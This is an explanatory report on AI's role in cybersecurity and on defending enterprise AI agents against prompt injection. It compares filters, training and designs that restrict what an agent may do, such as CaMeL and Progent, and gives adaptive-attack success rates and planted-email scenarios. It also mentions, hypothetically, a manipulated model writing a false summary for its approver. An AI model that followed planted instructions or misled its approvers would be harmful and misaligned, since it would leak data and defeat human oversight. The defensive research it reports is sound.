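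Staged release gives vetted users a new model first. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to Glasswing's partners, then released Claude Fable 5 to the public with hacking-related work blocked. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also describes giving customers only the model's results. For example, a customer's security product might run Mythos 5 in the background and return suggested patches, with no way for the customer to ask the model for an exploit. This should be harder to abuse than a chat window, although a detailed description of a flaw is also useful to an attacker. Anthropic limits its own scanning service to code the customer owns.

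On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The pause doesn't affect models already available or other companies' models, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four to seven months. How much the pause helps security therefore depends on what defenders do with the extra time.

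Glasswing shows how short defenders' head start can be. Within about four months of Mythos Preview, anyone could download a model nearly as good at building exploits. In early November, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers still had no known fix. Glasswing's partners may have fixed a much larger share of the flaws in their own products, but outsiders can't count those fixes.

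### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Microsoft (2025) wrote that the growth of AI "benefits both sides". A year later, according to Coker, the company said attackers were getting the advantages first and defenders had to close the gap. Microsoft sells the AI-based defences it recommends for closing that gap.

This view assumes that attackers can adopt new tools faster than companies can, and there are good reasons to think so. An attacker needs no approval to try a new model and loses little if nine attempts out of ten fail, while a company has to test each change and keep its systems running. The 43-day median for patching is also consistent with this. But even if attackers benefit first, as Microsoft claims, they may not stay ahead. Microsoft also expects AI to speed up defenders' discovery, analysis and response.

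deSouza expects defenders to come out ahead eventually. Once developers use AI to check code before releasing it, programs should become harder to attack than ever, after a dangerous period in which attackers search the old code too. This assumes that developers remove flaws faster than they create new ones.

The number of flaws in a program depends heavily on how quickly developers repair them. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and new code adds 100 a year. If developers repair 40% of the existing flaws each year, the total falls towards 250, at which point they repair 100 a year, as many as new code adds. If they repair only 5%, it rises towards 2,000. Finding flaws faster doesn't help in the second case if developers are already writing and testing as many fixes as they can. AI could raise the repair rate, but it could also raise the number of new flaws if companies use it to write more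 code with less checking.

Defenders also have to fix the flaws that attackers would find. VulnCheck reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and doubts that the rest are of much use to them. But the number would also be low if maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers noticed them, which is the purpose of Glasswing. The ledger's 1,654 duplicates are more informative, because VulnCheck thinks other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If it is right, different searchers tend to find the same flaws, so each repair removes one that attackers might otherwise find, but every month of delay gives them a chance to find it first.

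Better code would still leave attackers many ways in. Exploits accounted for only about a third of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025. Attackers can also use stolen passwords, persuasive phone calls and excessive permissions, even when a program has no flaws.

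## Protecting enterprise AI systems

Model training and input filters make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but they don't change what an agent may do, so an instruction that gets past them can cause as much damage as it would without them. Restricting an agent's access limits that damage, even if the model follows every planted instruction it reads. It also helps against stolen tokens and unpatched servers, which have caused more of the known incidents than prompt injection has.

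### Training and filters

Developers train a model to resist injection by giving it many tasks in which a document or web page contains planted instructions, and rewarding answers that ignore those instructions. A filter is a separate program, often a small AI model, that reads incoming text before the main model does and removes or flags anything that looks like an injection. Companies that can't retrain a model can change the prompt instead, for example by marking outside text with special symbols or repeating the user's request after it.

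Developers usually test such defences with a fixed collection of known attacks. A defence can learn to recognise those attacks without resisting new ones, so a low attack success rate may be very weak evidence of security.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who could see how each attempt went and revise it. For each defence, they chose the attack method they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave.

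| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of adapting attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Changes to the prompt | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
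| Check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Against fixed attacks, the success rate had been 2% for MetaSecAlign and as low as 1% for the first two prompt changes. The percentages in the table come from different tests, so they don't show which defence is best. People and an automated attacker both tried a subset of the scenarios. The automated attacker succeeded 69% of the time, while the people collectively succeeded in every scenario.

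The attackers had advantages that a criminal would usually lack. For example, they could see a filter's confidence that a text was malicious. A 90% success rate therefore means that a determined attacker with enough feedback will probably find a malicious email that gets through, not that nine out of ten such emails would. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell AI models, and Model Armor is a Google product, so the findings don't favor their employers.

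*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with a weaker and more realistic attacker, which could see only whether an injection had worked and had six rounds to improve each one. It used AgentDojo, a common test in which an agent works with simulated tools, such as a bank account, and reads material that contains injections. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28% of the adapted ones succeeded. Without any defence, 52% succeeded. The filter therefore helped, but it was far from the complete protection that the fixed test had suggested.

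Training has also produced better results. Nasr and colleagues had argued that training helps only if developers keep generating new attacks against the model as it learns. *SecPO* (2026) describes a method that does this. On a small Llama model trained this way, three types of adaptive attack succeeded 10.5% of the time on average, compared with 89.6% for the same model with MetaSecAlign's training. The SecPO training had not included those types of attack, and the model remained about as useful as before. The method's developers ran this test themselves, and a 10.5% success rate is still high if attackers can try as often as they like. But together with the results for Claude Fable 5.1, which resisted every injection that reached it in the coding tests, this result suggests that the failures of 2025 were partly due to the particular training methods used.

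Ordinary program code can check a model's output too. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that didn't fail used code to check each answer before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Code can easily search for a known password, but a company can't give it a list of every confidential sentence in its files.

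### Designs that hold when the model is fooled

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes a general rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The best-known design of this kind, CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), separates the model that plans the work from the model that reads outside material.

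Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send Anna the report she requested in her last email.

1. The planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program that finds Anna's email, gets the name of the report, fetches the report and sends it to Anna.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the name of the report. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its origin and the people who may see it.
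4. Before each action, the software checks these labels against the company's rules.

If the email contains an instruction to send the payroll file to a stranger, the program doesn't follow it, because it has no such step. The instruction could still make the second model return "payroll" as the name of the report. In that case, the software uses the labels to check whether Anna is allowed to see the payroll file, and refuses to send it to her if she isn't.

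CaMeL's own evaluation used AgentDojo and OpenAI's o3 model. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection of the kind it was built to stop succeeded. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

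The result doesn't cover every attack. CaMeL treats the employee's request as trustworthy, so an employee who pastes an attacker's text into that request defeats the separation. CaMeL's developers also showed that an outsider can infer private information from what the agent does.

Narisetty and colleagues object more generally that researchers had tested CaMeL and similar designs mainly with fixed attacks, the same method that had made the twelve broken defences look strong. Five of CaMeL's developers later helped to break those twelve defences, which did not include CaMeL. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested one such design, Progent, which checks every action against rules about what the agent may do. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically to defeat it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The test was small, with one weak model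 and one handwritten attack.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall. Three others that restrict the agent's actions, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept the attacker's success rate to 11% or less for every kind of task in AgentDojo. Some of the researchers had helped to develop DRIFT and ROPE, which gave them a reason to favour this approach, but none had worked on CaMeL or Progent. These designs seem to withstand attackers who adapt much better than filters do, although nobody has yet tested them as hard as Nasr and colleagues tested the twelve earlier defences.

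### One assistant with and without limits

A company can apply the same idea without rebuilding its agents. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an unsupervised agent have at most two of three abilities in any one session: reading untrusted material, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with outsiders. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft but also covers damage within the company, such as an assistant deleting files.

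Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. In the version below, a sales manager asks the assistant to read the morning's new messages and answer the routine ones. One message contains a hidden instruction to find the company's price list and send it to an outside address. This version assumes that the model follows the instruction whenever it reads it.

| Set-up | What happens to the price list | What the manager gives up |
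|---|---|---|
| No limits | The assistant emails it to the attacker | Nothing |
| Reads mail from known senders only | The assistant never sees the instruction | Help with messages from new customers |
| No access to older mail or files | The assistant can't find it | Replies that draw on past correspondence |
| Sends only after approval | It waits in a draft for the manager to check | Time spent on checking |

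None of these limits is perfect. An attacker who has taken over a supplier's mailbox counts as a known sender, and a manager in a hurry may approve the draft. Meta cautions about users who confirm warnings blindly.

Human approval works better when an agent rarely asks for it. If the agent asks 100 times a day and a manager spends ten seconds on each request, checking takes about 17 minutes a day and is probably careless. If the agent asks only before sending files outside the company, it might make five requests a day, and the manager could spend a minute on each and still save about 12 minutes. The approval screen should also show the actual recipient and attachment, because a manipulated model could write a false summary.

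A limit on spending or recipients can't replace this judgement entirely. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a software subscription is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but renewing would commit the company to a new contract. OpenAI recommends that an independent check stop such a payment until a person approves it. Anthropic offers users the option of reviewing the agent's whole plan before it starts. That reduces interruptions, but a plan approved in advance helps only if the agent can't depart from it after reading something malicious.

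### Identities and keys for agents

A company can't restrict agents it doesn't know about. In May 2026, security agencies from five countries jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It recommends keeping a register of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent that isn't listed. This would keep employees' unapproved AI tools out of company systems, but it wouldn't stop someone from pasting customer records into a chatbot.

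Each agent also needs its own identity, separate from that of the employee it works for. If ten agents share one key, the company can't tell which of them deleted a file, and it has to disconnect all ten to stop one. OpenAI recommends that records link each action to the agent, the task and the person who requested it.

Credentials should expire when the task ends. In the Nx attack, most of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later, and the group that destroyed one victim's cloud system did not start until two days after the theft. A token valid for one hour would have been useless by then. Short lifetimes do less against a thief who acts at once, and they don't stop prompt injection, because an agent following injected instructions uses its own valid credential.

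What an agent is allowed to do therefore matters as much as how long its permissions last. Under the principle of least privilege, a scheduling agent can read the calendar of the person who asked for a meeting, but not everyone's. The agencies also advise checking permission before each action. An agent that checks only when it starts may keep using access the company has since withdrawn.

Records of what agents do won't prevent an attack, but investigators need them afterwards. A fooled agent's actions look authorised, so a useful record also includes what the agent read beforehand. The agencies recommend logging what agents retrieve and preventing agents from changing the logs.

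After the JadePuffer attack, Clark advised companies not to keep cloud passwords or keys to AI services on internet-facing servers that run AI agents. Companies can keep these credentials in a separate store that is out of reach of any program outsiders can contact. Clark also recommends limiting which addresses these servers can connect to, so that an intruder can't easily send data out or attack other machines from them. These measures protect against a flaw like the one in Langflow even before the company installs the patch.

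Microsoft says most of what its testers exploit "has nothing to do with AI." In Coker's account, this remark comes between Microsoft's advice on logins and permissions and its complaint about excessive access, so it probably refers to how companies manage identities. It doesn't show that AI products are hard to attack, and it comes without a count of the tests behind it. If anything, it strengthens the case for controlling agents' access, because Microsoft includes agents among the identities companies need to manage, and an attacker who takes over an agent gets whatever access it has.

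### What the official guidance agrees on

CISA released the joint advice on 1 May with America's National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, including the National Cyber Security Centre (CISA, 2026). The agencies treat AI security as part of ordinary cybersecurity and recommend several layers of protection, including filters, which they expect to help only partly.

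The American standards agency NIST asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that basic security principles still apply but need adapting. The Technology Policy Institute's review of the responses, *Securing AI Agent Systems*, found that the most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of writing new ones. According to the institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), respondents also repeatedly asked for limited credentials, least privilege, human oversight that depends on the risk, and fixed rules enforced outside the model.

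Nobody in this discussion expects better models alone to solve the problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from an industry body for AI developers, calls prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness". David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had already advised companies to plan for successful injections. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, publishes a list of the top ten risks for AI agents, and both the joint advice and OpenAI's guide refer readers to it. The list helps a company work out what could go wrong, but it doesn't measure how well any defence works.

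The main disagreement is about how much to trust agents with. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information. OpenAI, which sells agents, describes how to let them process invoices and work on private code under supervision. The agencies also suggest that a second AI agent could check new tasks against company policy. Narisetty and colleagues point out that an attacker can fool a model used as a guard too, so a second agent may catch some mistakes but can't replace fixed rules.

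Agreement among so many organisations is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share assumptions and cite each other's frameworks. The joint advice illustrates its risks with invented scenarios and acknowledges that methods for testing agents' security are still immature. The NIST summary reports opinions, many of them from companies that sell AI or security products. Tests like *AutoDojo* provide experimental evidence for restricting an agent's actions. The evidence for registers, short-lived credentials and least privilege comes mainly from incidents in which attackers exploited their absence. No published study compares the number of breaches at companies that follow the advice with the number at companies that don't.

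### Whether a restricted agent is still worth buying

Companies buy agents so they can hand over work without specifying every step, but agents are most exposed to attack when their instructions are open-ended. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left open. Some requests gave every detail, some left details such as the amount of a bill to a document, and others left the action itself open, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list. Fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time on the to-do-list kind and about 64% and 43% of the time on the other two. The defenses Progent and DRIFT often allow only reading during open-ended tasks, which blocks the attacker but can also prevent the agent from doing the job.

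Defences vary widely in how much they reduce the share of tasks that agents complete when not under attack. DRIFT lowered that share from 70% to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL caused the largest drop of the ten defences on four of the five models, while Progent and ROPE lowered the share by at most seven percentage points. Filters can cause larger drops than these two. PIGuard and Protect AI's filter removed so much harmless text that agents completed between a quarter and a half fewer tasks.

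At CaMeL's originally reported rates, a company that gives its agent 1,000 tasks a month would get 770 done instead of 840, leaving 70 more for its staff. That loss is reasonable if the agent handles payments or medical records, but probably not if it summarises public news, where a successful injection would do little harm. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) sets a useful standard for such comparisons, under which a defence that detects an injection but leaves the user's task unfinished has not fully succeeded.

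Supporters of limits can also reply that companies don't have to apply the same ones all the time. Under Meta's rule, an agent can research a question on the open web first, then lose its ability to communicate with outsiders before it opens internal files. The agencies recommend starting with narrow permissions and widening them as the company gains experience. Limits may lead companies to use agents more, since the respondents in Riggs and colleagues' summary said security concerns were a barrier to adoption.

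These replies work less well for agents that run unattended. Meta concedes that its rule is hard to apply to background work, where stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* says general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. A company that wants such guarantees today would have to replace one assistant that does everything with several narrower agents, such as one that reads customers' emails but can't send anything and another that pays invoices but never reads email.
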